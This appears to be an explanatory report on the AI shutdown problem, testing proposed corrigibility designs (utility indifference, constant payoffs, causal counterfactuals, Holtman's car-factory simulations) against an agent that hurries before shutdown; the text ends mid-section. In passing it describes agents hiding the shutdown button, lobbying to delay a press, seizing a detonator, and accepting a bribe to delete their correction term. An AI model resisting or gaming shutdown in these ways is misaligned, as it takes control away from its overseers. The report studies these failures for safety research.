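# Do proposed solutions to the shutdown problem stop an AI agent hurrying before it is shut down?

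## Why would an agent that expects shutdown hurry?

The shutdown problem is how to design an artificial agent that does useful work, shuts down when people tell it to, and doesn't try to prevent or cause that instruction. An agent here is an AI system that chooses actions in pursuit of a goal, whether it steers a robot arm or writes software. The problem comes from AI safety research, and philosophers who work on decision theory (the study of how to choose under uncertainty) have also taken it up. The problem arises because an agent that has stopped running can do no more work towards its goal, so most goals give it some reason to keep running.

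Nearly all the writing on the shutdown problem concerns agents that interfere with the off switch. But expecting shutdown can also change how an agent behaves when it leaves the switch alone, by making it hurry. In this report, hurrying means taking early, smaller or irreversible gains because shutdown is coming. For example, an agent may take a small gain today when it would otherwise have waited for a larger one, or settle some matter permanently while it still can. Few papers on the shutdown problem discuss hurrying directly, so for most designs we have to work out from the design's formulas whether it prevents hurrying. The question already has some practical interest, since *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) found that current models occasionally interpret a stop request as a deadline.

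### What a solution has to achieve

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, set the problem out formally. They call an agent corrigible if it cooperates when its makers try to correct it, and they study shutdown because it is the crudest form of correction. Their model has three steps: the agent acts, the programmers press a shutdown button or leave it alone, and the agent, having seen which, acts again. The programmers have written down a goal for the agent's normal work, but it is a first attempt and may contain mistakes. The task is to turn that goal into one that meets five requirements:

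1. The agent has an incentive to shut down if someone presses the button.
2. It has no incentive to prevent the press.
3. It has no incentive to press the button itself or to cause anyone else to.
4. It builds other agents, or successors to itself, only if they obey shutdown commands too.
5. Otherwise it pursues its normal goal as well as it can.

Soares and colleagues knew of no design that met all five requirements, and later authors have mostly worked with shorter lists. Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, asks for agents that shut down when someone presses the button, don't try to prevent or cause the press, and otherwise pursue goals competently. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, drops the ban on causing shutdown, because it might be good for an agent whose actions would lead to catastrophe to encourage people to shut it down.

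None of these lists includes a requirement about timing. An agent could stop as soon as the button is pressed, never touch the button, and still spend its last day grabbing whatever it can. It could even justify this by the fifth requirement, since grabbing may be the best way to serve its normal goal in the time left.

### Expected utility, and the difference between hurrying and resisting

Most of the formal work describes agents as maximisers of expected utility. Utility is a number for how well an outcome serves the agent's goal. An action's expected utility is the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. *A Pedagogical Guide to Corrigibility*, an introduction to the 2015 paper, explains this with a casino. A gamble that pays $100 on the roll of a six and $10 otherwise has an expected value of $25. If the casino swaps the die for a coin, so that the larger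 prize comes up half the time, the expected value rises to $55. A gambler who cares only about expected winnings would pay something for the swap.

An agent facing a shutdown button gets one amount of utility if it keeps running and another if it stops, and its actions may change the odds. Soares and colleagues prove that if shutdown is worth too little to the agent, it will in some cases give up something it values to make the press less likely. If shutdown is worth too much, the agent will give up something it values to get the button pressed. Thornley describes a choice between three actions. Under Leave, the agent doesn't interfere and the button is pressed with some probability *g*. Prevent lowers that probability, and Cause raises it.

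Resisting shutdown means acting to make shutdown less likely or later. This is worthwhile only if the agent can affect the odds. If the probability of a press is the same whatever the agent does, Prevent is a waste of effort. But the agent still uses that probability to weigh what each plan would yield with and without shutdown, so the probability can still determine which plan is best. An agent with no influence over its own shutdown can therefore have a reason to hurry. The theorems in both papers are about manipulating the button, but this consequence follows from the same arithmetic.

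(Words like "expects" are a shorthand in all of this. They mean that the agent acts as if it held certain probabilities and valued certain outcomes.)

### The two-day example

A small example makes the point exact, and it can serve as a test for each design. An agent will run on day one and may or may not be running on day two. Call *p* the real probability that shutdown comes in between, and suppose that nothing the agent does can change *p*. It has two plans:

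- **Rush** yields 4 on day one and nothing later.
- **Build** yields 1 on day one, and 8 on day two if the agent is still running.

Rush is worth 4 whatever happens. Build is worth 1 for certain plus 8 with probability 1 − *p*, so its expected value is 1 + 8(1 − *p*), which equals 4 when *p* = 0.625. An ordinary maximiser, meaning an agent that maximises expected utility using the real *p*, builds when *p* is lower than this and rushes when it is higher.

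| Real probability of shutdown, *p* | Value of Rush | Value of Build | Ordinary maximiser |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 4 | 8.92 | builds |
| 0.25 | 4 | 7 | builds |
| 0.5 | 4 | 5 | builds |
| 0.625 | 4 | 4 | has no preference |
| 0.7 | 4 | 3.4 | rushes |
| 0.9 | 4 | 1.8 | rushes |

Rush and Build can be pictured as two ways to use a stock of material. Rush uses all of it on day one, while Build uses a little and puts the rest into something that brings a benefit the next day. After the agent has rushed, neither it nor anyone who takes over from it can go back and build, because the material is gone. So Rush represents locking in an outcome as well as being impatient.

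Suppose *p* is 0.7 in the same example, but the agent can now lower it. By giving up its 1 on day one, it can hide the button and cut the chance of shutdown to 0.1. Building would then be worth 8 × 0.9 = 7.2, well above the 4 from Rush, so the agent would resist and carry on building. If the button is out of its reach again, its best plan is Rush. In this case at least, securing the button and doing nothing else stops the agent from resisting but leads it to hurry instead.

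The published case most like the example is Exploit or Invest, from Thornley (2025), *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*. An agent managing a user's money has two options. Exploit adds $1 at the first step and nothing at the second. Invest adds nothing at the first step and $3 at the second, provided the agent is still running. Thornley sets the chance of early shutdown at one per cent because the case is meant to show that a certain kind of agent can make long-term investments. Invest then has an expected value of $2.97, against $1 for Exploit, so an ordinary expected-value maximiser picks Invest. It would switch to Exploit if the chance of shutdown rose above two thirds.

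At *p* = 0.9, someone might reasonably want the agent to rush. If the agent is very likely to be gone tomorrow and nobody else can do its work, 4 today is the best anyone will get. Whether hurrying is a fault depends largely on what happens after the shutdown. If people or a replacement agent can pick up the half-finished work and collect at least 3 of the 8, Build never does worse than Rush from the people's point of view, whatever *p* is. An agent that counts only what it brings about while it is running will ignore this later gain, and will rush when its users would have preferred it to leave the stock alone.

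People press the button largely because they suspect that the agent's goal is wrong, and Soares and colleagues treat the normal goal as untrusted for this reason. If the goal is wrong, the agent may rush to secure 4 units of something nobody wants before people can correct it.

Thorstad argues that the usual case for expecting agents to resist shutdown relies on strong assumptions about what they care about, because an agent may have several goals, and these may include respecting human preferences. The example of hurrying also relies on a strong assumption, that the agent cares only about the yields listed in the table. An agent that also minded using up a resource its users wanted to keep would have a threshold higher than 0.625, or no threshold at all.

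### Shutdown risk as a discount rate

Real agents run for many more than two steps, and the chance of shutdown may hang over every one of them. Its effect is then the same as that of a familiar device. In reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which agents learn from rewards, designers usually discount the future: a reward *t* steps away counts for γ^*t* times its face value, where γ (the discount factor) is a number between 0 and 1. Fedus, Gelada and colleagues (2019), in *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons*, build on an argument by Sozou from 1998 that derives such discounting from the risk of not surviving. An agent can collect a later reward only if it is still there to collect it. So a reward *r* at time *t* has a present value of

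*s*(*t*) × *r*,

where *s*(*t*) is the probability of surviving until *t*. If the agent faces the same known chance *h* of shutdown at each step, then *s*(*t*) = (1 − *h*)^*t*. That is ordinary discounting with γ = 1 − *h*, so γ is the probability, at each step, of carrying on to the next.

If an agent has a five per cent chance of being shut down at each step, a reward of 100 that is ten steps away is worth 100 × 0.95^10, or about 60. If the chance is twenty per cent, the reward is worth about 11, and the agent would rather have 12 immediately. The two-day example applies the same discount over one step, with γ equal to 1 − *p*. Build is worth 1 + 8γ, and the agent builds as long as γ is above 0.375.

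The curve changes shape if the agent doesn't know how great the risk is. Fedus and colleagues show that, for one natural way of modelling this uncertainty, the survival probability is 1/(1 + *kt*), where *k* is the average risk per unit of time. With *k* at 0.2, a reward ten steps away keeps a third of its value, compared with about 14 per cent if the agent knew the risk was 0.2. It keeps more because an agent that lasts ten steps probably faced a below-average risk all along. This uncertainty weakens the agent's incentive to take early gains, most of all when the alternative is far away.

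A discount factor that a designer builds in enters the agent's calculation in the same way as one that comes from the risk of shutdown, but only the second changes when the agent learns more about that risk. An agent with a built-in γ of 0.3 picks Rush whether or not anyone plans to shut it down. Hurry, by contrast, is the change in behaviour that comes with a change in *p*. An agent hurries if, for example, it is building on Monday, learns that its operators will probably retire it that night, and starts using up the stock.

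Thornley proves that the more patient an agent is, the more it will give up early on to prevent or cause a later press of the button, so making agents impatient could reduce their resistance to shutdown. An agent too impatient to care about day two would have little reason to protect its chance of reaching it, but it would also choose Rush at every value of *p*, including zero.

### What hurry depends on

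The ordinary maximiser hurries in the two-day example because three things are true at once.

1. **Early gains trade off against later ones.** The agent can have 4 now only by giving up an 8 that it would collect if it kept running. If Rush left the stock intact, the agent would take the 4 and then build anyway, and *p* would make no difference.
2. **Gains made before shutdown still count if shutdown comes.** Suppose instead that shutdown reduced the agent's whole score to zero. Rush would be worth 4(1 − *p*) and Build 9(1 − *p*), so Build would win at every *p* short of certainty. There is no point in banking gains that shutdown will cancel.
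3. **The weight on early shutdown follows the real *p*.** The weight on early shutdown is how much the case of early shutdown counts in the agent's choice. For an ordinary maximiser it simply is *p*. A designer could arrange for it to be some other number *w*, and Build would then score 1 + 8(1 − *w*).

The first condition is hard to change, because much useful work involves giving up something now for more later. If proposals for solving the shutdown problem affect hurry at all, they do so through the second or third condition. So for each design, we need to find out which condition it breaks, if any, and how.

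Breaking the third condition doesn't guarantee patience. If *w* is fixed at 0.5, Build scores 5 and the agent builds even when shutdown is practically certain. If *w* is fixed at 0.9, Build scores 1.8 and the agent rushes even when the chance of shutdown is one in a hundred. Neither agent reacts to news about its shutdown, so neither hurries in the strict sense, but the second always behaves as an ordinary maximiser would in its last hours. A design therefore has to set the weight at a sensible level as well as make it independent of *p*.

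An agent can also make the opposite mistake and plan as if shutdown were not coming. At *p* = 0.9, an agent that builds regardless has an expected yield of 1.8, when it could have had 4. Nine times out of ten it ends with 1 and some unfinished work. Thornley's 2025 paper criticises earlier designs by Armstrong and Holtman for this. Their agents behave as if they were certain to go on running, so they keep making long-term investments even when they will very probably be shut down before seeing any return. Ignoring the risk can also stop shutdown from deterring bad behaviour.

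Unfinished work can be dangerous as well as wasteful. Soares and colleagues imagine an agent that is partway through constructing a building when the shutdown signal arrives. If it immediately stops controlling its heavy machinery, it may endanger people nearby, but if it first takes down everything it has built, parts of the agent must keep running for hours or days. *A Pedagogical Guide to Corrigibility* describes an AI that coordinates drones around the world and should land them before it shuts down. If it plans as though the shutdown button won't be pressed, it will give up nothing in advance to make sure it can land them. People therefore want an agent to make some preparations for shutdown. Landing the drones early because shutdown is likely is a sensible response to *p*, and a design that makes an agent ignore *p* to stop it rushing may also prevent this kind of preparation.

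## Does compensating an agent for being shut down stop it hurrying?

The oldest technical proposal for the shutdown problem, utility indifference, is to compensate the agent. If shutdown would reduce the agent's utility, its designers add the lost amount back, so that it expects the same utility whether or not anyone presses the button. This was meant to stop agents resisting shutdown, but it also stops them hurrying in the two-day example, because an agent that shuts down halfway through a job gets the same utility as if it had carried on and finished.

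### From a detonator to a formula

Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, imagines people who don't fully understand an AI's motives and want to be able to destroy it if it turns on them. They set up explosives and have someone ready to detonate them. A very capable AI would take control of the detonator, or of the person holding it, before misbehaving. Armstrong proposes making the AI indifferent to whether the explosives go off, while leaving the rest of its goal unchanged. The AI then has no reason to spend effort on the detonator, and people can make the change without understanding the goal.

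Let *X* be a chance event that equals 1 with probability *p*, in which case the explosives go off, and 0 otherwise. Armstrong groups together all the possible worlds that share the same history up to *X*. Within each group, worlds with *X* = 0 keep their original utility. Worlds with *X* = 1 get

original utility − (average utility when *X* = 1) + (average utility when *X* = 0).

The two averages in each group are now equal. Armstrong proves that, until *X* happens, the agent makes the same decisions whatever *p* is. This rules out any hurrying in response to *p*, although Armstrong doesn't mention hurrying in the proof.

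Soares and colleagues put the idea into their three-step model. The programmers supply two utility functions. The normal utility, *N*, scores the agent's ordinary work, and the shutdown utility, *S*, is highest when the agent shuts down properly. If the agent's first action is *a*, its total utility is

- *N*, if nobody presses the button;
- *S* + *f*(*a*), if somebody does.

The correction term *f*(*a*) is

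*f*(*a*) = E[*N* | no press; *a*] − E[*S* | press; *a*],

where E[*N* | no press; *a*] means the normal utility that the agent expects after action *a*, given that nobody presses the button. This part of *f* is a bonus that replaces what the agent loses by stopping. The part with the minus sign is a penalty that cancels whatever it would gain from shutdown, so that it has no reason to bring a press about.

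The effect on the agent's first action follows in four steps.

1. If nobody presses the button, the agent expects E[*N* | no press; *a*].
2. If somebody does, it expects E[*S* | press; *a*] + *f*(*a*).
3. Write out *f*(*a*) in step 2 and the two *S* terms cancel, which leaves E[*N* | no press; *a*] again.
4. The agent's overall expected utility is an average of these two figures, weighted by the probabilities of no press and of a press. The figures are equal, so the weights make no difference.

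The agent therefore ranks its first actions by expected normal utility given that nobody presses the button. Once somebody has pressed it, no later action can change *f*(*a*), so the agent just maximises *S* and shuts down.

In the two-day example, *N* is the total yield and *S* is 0 for a proper shutdown. Rush scores 4 if the agent keeps running, and 0 + (4 − 0) = 4 if it is shut down. Build scores 9 if the agent keeps running, and 0 + (9 − 0) = 9 if it is shut down. The agent compares 9 with 4 and builds at every *p* below 1, in effect giving early shutdown zero weight. Soares and colleagues don't discuss hurrying, but they state the general result that, before it learns whether anyone has pressed the button, the agent acts exactly like one that pursues the normal goal and believes nobody will press it.

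The formula is undefined at *p* = 1, because there are no worlds without a press to average over. In a later note, *Indifference utility functions*, Armstrong bases the compensation on worlds where someone presses the button but the press fails to take effect. If designers leave a small chance of such a failure, the average is always defined, and the agent builds even when it knows that a press is coming.

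Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*, come close to explicitly aiming for an agent that doesn't hurry. They want an agent to pursue one reward until a certain time and another afterwards. Before the change, it should act, and make long-term plans, as if no change were coming. Their example is a robot that hands out wristbands to adults at the door of a concert and later serves drinks to anyone wearing one. Because it expects to be rewarded for serving drinks, the robot gives everyone a wristband. This earns it 0.99 on average, against about 0.50 for giving them only to people who look old enough. Armstrong and O'Rourke add a corrective reward at the moment of the change, equal to the most the robot could still have earned under the old reward minus what it now expects under the new one. This makes the robot give wristbands only to people who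 look old enough. They prove that an agent with this correction acts optimally for the old reward right up to the change.

Compensation doesn't remove other sources of impatience. An agent with a built-in discount factor of 0.3 still rushes at every *p*. Compensation also covers only the event that the designers specify. A reader commenting on *AI indifference through utility manipulation*, an online post in which Armstrong presented the idea, points out that an AI indifferent to the explosives would still worry about other ways of being shut down, such as a call to the power plant. Those other ways can also make an agent hurry. If someone cuts the power without touching the button with probability *q*, Build is worth 1 + 8(1 − *q*), and the agent rushes once *q* passes 0.625.

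### What the agent gives up

The compensated agent chooses Build even at *p* = 0.9, where Build actually yields 1.8 on average and Rush yields 4. Whenever *p* is above 0.625, it gets 8*p* − 5 less on average than an ordinary maximiser, a loss of 0.6 at *p* = 0.7 and 2.92 at *p* = 0.99. The loss can be greater over a longer run. With a 20 per cent chance of shutdown at each step, a compensated agent would turn down 99 now for an 11 per cent chance of collecting 100 ten steps later.

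Thornley objects to this over-investment in the designs of Armstrong and Holtman. But the loss is measured by the agent's normal goal, so it matters less if people are pressing the button because that goal is wrong.

The lack of preparation for shutdown is harder to excuse. Soares and colleagues imagine an agent at the start of a construction project, writing the software that will control its heavy machinery. It could program the machines to halt safely when someone presses the shutdown button. They prove that the agent won't make even the smallest sacrifice to do this, however bad the alternative is.

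The two-day example shows why. Suppose the agent can build carefully, which lowers its utility by 0.1 on day one and guarantees a safe halt. Careful building yields 8.9 if nobody presses the button. Ordinary building yields 9, but a press then causes an accident, which has a shutdown utility of −1,000 instead of 0. After a press, the correction term brings ordinary building to −1,000 + (9 + 1,000) = 9 and careful building to 0 + 8.9 = 8.9. The correction cancels the accident's entire penalty, so the agent skips the precaution at every *p*. Arbital's *Utility indifference*, an introductory article on the method, describes the agent as behaving as if its normal utility were its whole utility function. Similarly, the guarantee in *Human Control* (2023) that such an agent will obey holds only if nothing the agent does beforehand can leave it unable to obey.

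The same zero weight on early shutdown removes both the hurry and the preparation. (The agent can also have reasons to arrange a press in case of bad news, which is a separate fault.)

### A fixed payoff for shutting down

Before introducing the correction term, Soares and colleagues consider a simpler design, in which an agent that shuts down when someone presses the button gets a constant score *c*, whatever it did earlier. They set *c* to the most the agent could have earned without a press, which is 9 in the two-day example. Rush is then worth 4(1 − *p*) + 9*p*, or 4 + 5*p*, and Build is worth 9(1 − *p*) + 9*p*, or 9. Build wins by 5(1 − *p*), and this margin is the same for any value of *c*.

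This agent also doesn't hurry, though for a different reason. It gives shutdown its real probability, but if the button is pressed, the constant replaces whatever the agent earned on day one, so it can't secure early gains by hurrying.

This protection is easier to defeat than the correction term. Build's lead shrinks as *p* rises, and at *p* = 0.9 it is only 0.5. Suppose the designers' shutdown utility includes a tenth of the agent's day-one yield on top of the constant, as credit for finished work. Rush then scores 0.3 more than Build whenever shutdown comes, and the agent rushes once *p* is above about 0.94. With full credit, the threshold falls to 0.625, the same as for the ordinary maximiser. The correction term doesn't have this weakness, because it subtracts whatever the shutdown utility contains.

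A constant can also go out of date. If the agent has started building and half the stock spoils, so that day two will bring 2 instead of 8, it expects 3 if it carries on and 9 if someone presses the button, so it has a reason to get someone to press it. If good luck raises what it expects from carrying on to 20, it has a reason to prevent a press. Soares and colleagues make the same point with an agent that wins the lottery. They say a roughly correct constant may be good enough when the agent would have to give up a lot to interfere with the button, but they turn to the correction term because it adjusts to the agent's prospects.

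The constant does better, though, at getting the agent to prepare for shutdown. Suppose we extend the model so that ordinary building leaves the agent unable to shut down, and failing to shut down scores 0. Ordinary building is then worth 9(1 − *p*) and careful building is worth 8.9(1 − *p*) + 9*p*, so the agent builds carefully once *p* is above about one per cent. It does this without hurrying, because after a press its score depends on whether it shuts down properly and not on its day-one yield.

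### Acting as if shutdown were impossible

Another approach is to build an agent that behaves as if nobody could shut it down. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (Everitt, Lea and Hutter, 2018) calls this "ignorance" and lists it separately from indifference. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) uses the word in a stronger sense, for agents that cannot learn about the possibility of shutdown. Either kind of agent values Build at 9 and Rush at 4, so it builds.

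Armstrong and O'Rourke prove that the behaviour doesn't require ignorance. They compare two agents betting on a coin. One is convinced the coin will land tails, so it will bet on tails at any odds. The other has accurate beliefs but receives a fixed reward whenever the coin lands heads. It accepts the same bets, because its bet doesn't affect its score if the coin lands heads.

The general proof is short. Let *Z* be an event whose probability the agent can't influence, and let *V* be the value of a plan if *Z* is ruled out. An agent that gets a constant *c* whenever *Z* happens values the plan at

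*c* × P(*Z*) + *V* × (1 − P(*Z*)).

P(*Z*) is the same for every plan, so the plan with the highest *V* also has the highest total. In the two-day example, the agent compares 9(1 − *p*) + *cp* with 4(1 − *p*) + *cp*, which ranks the plans the same way as comparing 9 with 4.

So giving the agent a constant payoff for shutdown is equivalent to making it treat shutdown as impossible, as long as it can't affect the odds of being shut down. If it can, an agent with a badly chosen constant will try to change those odds, whereas one that treats shutdown as impossible has no reason to. The correction term makes an agent behave as if shutdown were impossible, even though it knows the real odds.

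| Design | Value of Rush | Value of Build | Build's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary maximiser | 4 | 9 − 8*p* | 5 − 8*p* |
| Correction term | 4 | 9 | 5 |
| Constant payoff of 9 | 4 + 5*p* | 9 | 5(1 − *p*) |
| Acting as if shutdown were impossible | 4 | 9 | 5 |

### Why not plant a false belief?

Designers could try to make an agent act as if shutdown were impossible by making it believe that. A reader of *AI indifference through utility manipulation* suggested setting the AI's initial probability for every world with an explosion to zero and scaling up the rest. Armstrong agreed that the effect would be the same, but "at the cost of making the AI believe impossible things". A very intelligent AI might work out that people had tampered with its beliefs, and why. It would still prefer to survive, so it might then try to correct those beliefs. If it survived an event it had considered impossible,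 it would also have to make sense of that.

One false belief can also lead an agent to others. Another reader observed that an AI convinced that it will survive might conclude that no meteor will hit the Earth, since a meteor would destroy the AI. Thornley's example is an agent that revises its beliefs about physics because the laws it knows imply that people can shut it down. Thornley also doubts that developers could reliably plant the original false belief.

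A planted belief stops an agent hurrying only while the agent holds it. If *p* is really 0.9 and the agent learns this on day one, it becomes an ordinary maximiser and switches to Rush. A compensated agent knows the real *p* from the start, so it won't switch for this reason.

Designers can also keep an agent's knowledge separate from its planning. In *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021), Holtman has the agent learn one model of the world from its observations and choose its actions using a second, edited model. The edits make the agent indifferent to chosen parts of the world, while the learned model stays as accurate as the evidence allows. Holtman warns that careless editing can make the agent useless, since deleting everything it values would leave it indifferent to everything.

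### Holtman's car factory

In *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, Holtman (2020) tested compensation in a simulated car factory over 25 time steps. At each step, the agent can build ten petrol cars, build ten electric ones, or build nine petrol cars and use its remaining capacity to lobby people to press a button that ends petrol production earlier or later than they otherwise would. A petrol car is worth 2 before the press and −2 after it, and an electric car is always worth 1. If the agent doesn't lobby, people press the button after step six.

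Without compensation, the agent lobbied to delay the button press whenever it had any lobbying power, and with enough power it delayed the press for the whole run. Holtman then added a correction that gives the agent extra reward when the button is pressed, equal to what it could have expected under the old rewards minus what it expects under the new ones. With this correction, at all five levels of lobbying power in the comparison, the agent built petrol cars for six steps, let people press the button and switched to electric cars.

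Those runs test resisting. The closest thing to a test of hurrying is in a companion paper, *AGI Agent Safety by Iteratively Improving the Utility Function* (2020), where Holtman gives the agent a single chance to make an investment that opens up new actions. Two uncorrected agents invested only if they could at least break even, after discounting, before people changed their goal. The corrected agent invested as if the change would never come, which Holtman calls "bureaucratic blindness" because bureaucracies often make decisions this way. The agent's choice closely resembles the one between Rush and Build, although it faces a new goal instead of a shutdown.

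The agent generally chooses as if nobody will press the button, but Holtman cautions against saying that it believes this. Its calculations contain an exact prediction of when the press will come, and in some corner cases the prediction affects what it does. These agents are also perfect optimisers in a toy world, where they foresee everything. Thornley points out that Armstrong and Holtman specify utility functions but give no method for training an agent to have them.

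Holtman disputes part of the finding that compensated agents have no reason to stay able to shut down, and attributes it partly to a modelling choice. Soares and colleagues treat the agent's utility function as something outside the world that nothing can damage. Holtman places it inside the world, where the agent could rewrite it, and proves that the agent will then protect its shutdown rewards as long as there is some chance that the shutdown button will be pressed. In the simulations, the agent left those rewards unchanged whenever changing them would have affected its behaviour after a press. Thornley still argues that Holtman's agents lack an incentive to preserve their ability to respond to shutdown commands.

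Holtman's formula suggests that each of them is right about something different. The correction subtracts what an agent with intact shutdown rewards would get after the press. An agent that has tampered with those rewards gets less than this and isn't compensated for the difference, so it has a reason not to tamper. But an agent with intact rewards would also suffer any loss caused by dangerous machinery, so the correction compensates for that loss. Careful building therefore still scores 8.9, against 9 for hurried building.

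The agent will also give up the correction if it is offered enough in return. In one simulation, a visitor offers it extra petrol cars for deleting the correction. It refuses four cars but accepts six, and then starts lobbying for delay. Without the correction, it would also have an ordinary maximiser's reason to hurry. A penalty of 10,000 for any change to its reward function raises the necessary bribe to about 5,000 cars, but Holtman warns that an agent with too large a penalty may devote a lot of resources to guarding against giant meteorites. Armstrong and O'Rourke point out that an agent could delete the corrective reward in their own scheme without losing anything in expectation. They suggest cancelling slightly less than the full value of the new reward, so that the agent would expect to lose something by deleting the correction.

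## Does treating the button as set from outside stop it hurrying?

Compensation stops an agent hurrying by giving early shutdown no weight, which also stops the agent preparing for shutdown. A causal-counterfactual design gives shutdown some weight, but the designers choose that weight, and it doesn't depend on the real probability of a press. The agent plans as if something outside its world fixed the button's state, regardless of what anyone does. In the basic two-day example such an agent doesn't hurry, although with a badly chosen weight it may rush at every *p*. The design also gives the agent a new reason to act drastically before the button time.

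### Intervening on the button

In the study of causation, an intervention, written do(pressed), forces a variable to take a value without changing its usual causes. Carey and Everitt's *Human Control* defines interventions using a model in which a rule determines each variable from its causes. An intervention replaces the button's rule with a constant. The agent can then work out what would follow from a press, but the press is not evidence about what led up to it.

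Conditioning on a press means treating it as an ordinary event, and so as evidence about its causes. Suppose the stock in the two-day example is faulty half the time, in which case building brings nothing on day two, and people press the button only when they find a fault. An agent that conditions on no press infers that the stock is sound and values Build at 9. An agent that uses do(not pressed) still allows for a fault and values Build at 1 + 0.5 × 8 = 5.

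The correction term in utility indifference uses conditioning, which can give an agent a reason to get the button pressed. Suppose people press for reasons unrelated to the stock, but the agent can rig up a device that presses the button whenever the stock is faulty. When the agent conditions on no press, Build scores 5 without the device and 9 with it, because no press then means that the stock is sound. The agent would therefore give up almost 4 points for a device that improves nothing. Under do(not pressed), Build scores 5 with or without the device. In *Translation counterfactual*, Armstrong calls the two approaches evidential and causal, and links the evidential one to paradoxes of this kind, known as outcome pumps.

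### A die that can overrule the button

Carey and Everitt credit the design to Jessica Taylor, an AI safety researcher who proposed it in 2016. In Taylor's construction, a hidden three-sided die determines whether the button works normally:

- With a very small probability ε, the die lands on *a*, and an invisible mechanism stops the button going down.
- With the same probability, it lands on *b*, and a mechanism presses the button automatically.
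- Otherwise the button responds to physical force as usual.

The agent can see the button but not the die. With *N* for the normal utility and *S* for the shutdown utility, as before, its total utility is

- *q* × *N*, if the die lands on *a*;
- (1 − *q*) × *S*, if it lands on *b*;
- 0 otherwise.

Here *q* is a constant between 0 and 1, which Taylor sets to a half for the discussion. In almost every possible world the agent scores zero whatever it does, so only the two rare cases affect its choices. In both of them, pushing the button or guarding it makes no difference to whether it goes down. The agent's expected utility is therefore

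ε × (*q* × E[*N* | do(not pressed)] + (1 − *q*) × E[*S* | do(pressed)]).

Because ε multiplies everything, it doesn't affect how the agent ranks its plans. The real probability *p* doesn't appear, and the weight on early shutdown is 1 − *q*. Armstrong suggests that radioactive decay or a distant cosmic event could serve as the die. If an action raises the chance of a press from a half to three quarters, the agent still weighs its two goals in the same ratio, because that ratio depends only on the overriding events.

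The rare event can also be ordinary. Armstrong and O'Rourke apply the method to their concert robot, which gave everyone a wristband so that it could serve more drinks later. Human staff check the ID of one guest in a hundred at random, and the designers make the drinks reward count only for those guests, positive if the guest has valid ID and negative if not. The robot can't affect who has valid ID, so it gives wristbands and drinks only to guests it believes are old enough.

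Until the button time, the agent optimises an average of *N* and *S*. It then sees whether the button has been pressed and optimises one of them. Taylor therefore predicts that the agent will try to gather resources beforehand and put off important decisions until afterwards, when it knows which goal they should serve.

Adding a third plan, Store, to the two-day example shows why. Store yields nothing on day one but keeps the whole stock free, so on day two the stock is worth 8 to either the normal goal or a safe shutdown. With *q* at a half, Store scores 8, while Build scores 4.5 if a shutdown after building is worth 0. The agent therefore keeps the stock instead of locking in an outcome. Gathering resources early could still harm people who need them, but the agent does it at every *p*, so this isn't hurrying in the strict sense.

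### Whether finished work counts after shutdown

Taylor doesn't discuss hurrying, but we can use the formula to work out whether the agent chooses Rush or Build once we know what the shutdown utility rewards. Suppose the shutdown utility is 0 for any proper shutdown, whatever work was done on day one. Rush then scores 4*q* and Build 9*q*, so the agent chooses Build for any *q* above 0.

Suppose instead that the shutdown utility counts the day-one yield, as designers might want if finished work is useful. Rush then scores 4 whether or not the button is pressed. Build scores 9 with weight *q* and 1 with weight 1 − *q*, or 1 + 8*q*. The agent builds if *q* is above 0.375, so it builds at Taylor's value of a half, where Build scores 5. If the shutdown utility gives only half credit for the day-one yield, the threshold falls to about 0.23.

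News about *p* doesn't change the plan in any of these cases. *Stop buttons and causal graphs*, an online post that arrives at the same design with even odds, describes an agent that ignores a human hand moving towards the button and switches off when it sees the button go down.

Under Armstrong and O'Rourke's definition, the agent can still hurry in one case, when a press becomes certain whatever it does. They require that the event standing in for "not pressed" is never more probable than the button really staying up, so in this case that event has probability zero and the agent pursues only the shutdown goal. If that goal counts day-one work, the agent switches to Rush. Taylor's die avoids this because there is always some chance that it will stop the button going down.

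### Setting the weight to the real probability

Designers who don't want to pick a number could set *q* to the real chance of no press, 1 − *p*. If the shutdown utility counts day-one work, Build then scores 1 + 8(1 − *p*), the same as for an ordinary maximiser, and the agent rushes once *p* is above 0.625. If the shutdown utility ignores day-one work, Build still scores higher than rushing, with 9(1 − *p*) against 4(1 − *p*).

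| Weight on the normal goal | Day-one work ignored after shutdown | Day-one work counted after shutdown |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed *q* | builds if *q* is above 0 | builds if *q* is above 0.375, at any *p* |
| *q* = 1 − *p* | builds at every *p* below 1 | builds only if *p* is below 0.625 |

So using the real probability brings hurry back only when finished work still counts after shutdown.

Taylor had worked on a design of this kind, formalising an idea of the AI researcher Chris Olah's in *Maximizing a quantity while ignoring effect through some channel*. Let π be the policy (the complete plan of action) that the agent adopts, π′ any policy it might consider, and *B* the state of the button. The score of π′ is

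*v*(π′) = Σ P(*B* = *b* | π) × E[*U* | do(*b*), π′],

summed over the possible button states *b*. The agent predicts the button from the policy it really follows, and then looks for the best policy with that prediction held fixed. A solution is a policy that is the best reply to its own prediction. The agent gains nothing by changing the odds of a press, but it does use the real odds.

This can have strange results in longer tasks. In one of Taylor's examples, an agent can make a paperclip on each of ten steps, and people press the button once it has made eight. The agent scores one point per paperclip if nobody presses the button, and one point per step spent shut down if somebody does. A reader worked out a solution in which the agent makes paperclips until the press with probability 5/9 and otherwise shuts down immediately. By the agent's own formula, this scores 50/9, about 5.6. The actual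 average is 10/9, because nobody presses the button when the agent shuts down at the start, so those ten idle steps earn nothing.

The prediction in this formula doesn't change with what the agent observes along the way. In another example from the comments, a fair coin is flipped, the agent makes either a staple or a paperclip, and the button is then pressed if the coin landed heads. Paperclips score only if the button is pressed, and staples only if it isn't. Looking at the coin would tell the agent which product will score, but it always makes whichever is worth more. Similarly, if *p* was 0.25 at the outset and the agent learns on day one that it has risen to 0.9, the agent carries on building. It therefore hurries if it knows from the start that the risk is high, but not in response to later warnings.

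The commenters disagreed about whether this was a fault. One thought that ignoring the coin was what the designers had asked for, since the coin matters only through the button. Another wanted an agent to treat signs of an approaching shutdown as a hint that its goal is wrong, and to start shutting down safely before it does more damage. That commenter said Taylor knew of a version that does this but isn't reflectively consistent, meaning that the agent would have reason to change how it makes decisions.

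### Bad bets and acting against people in advance

Taylor identifies two problems with the die, and both arise because the agent ignores nearly everything that is likely to happen.

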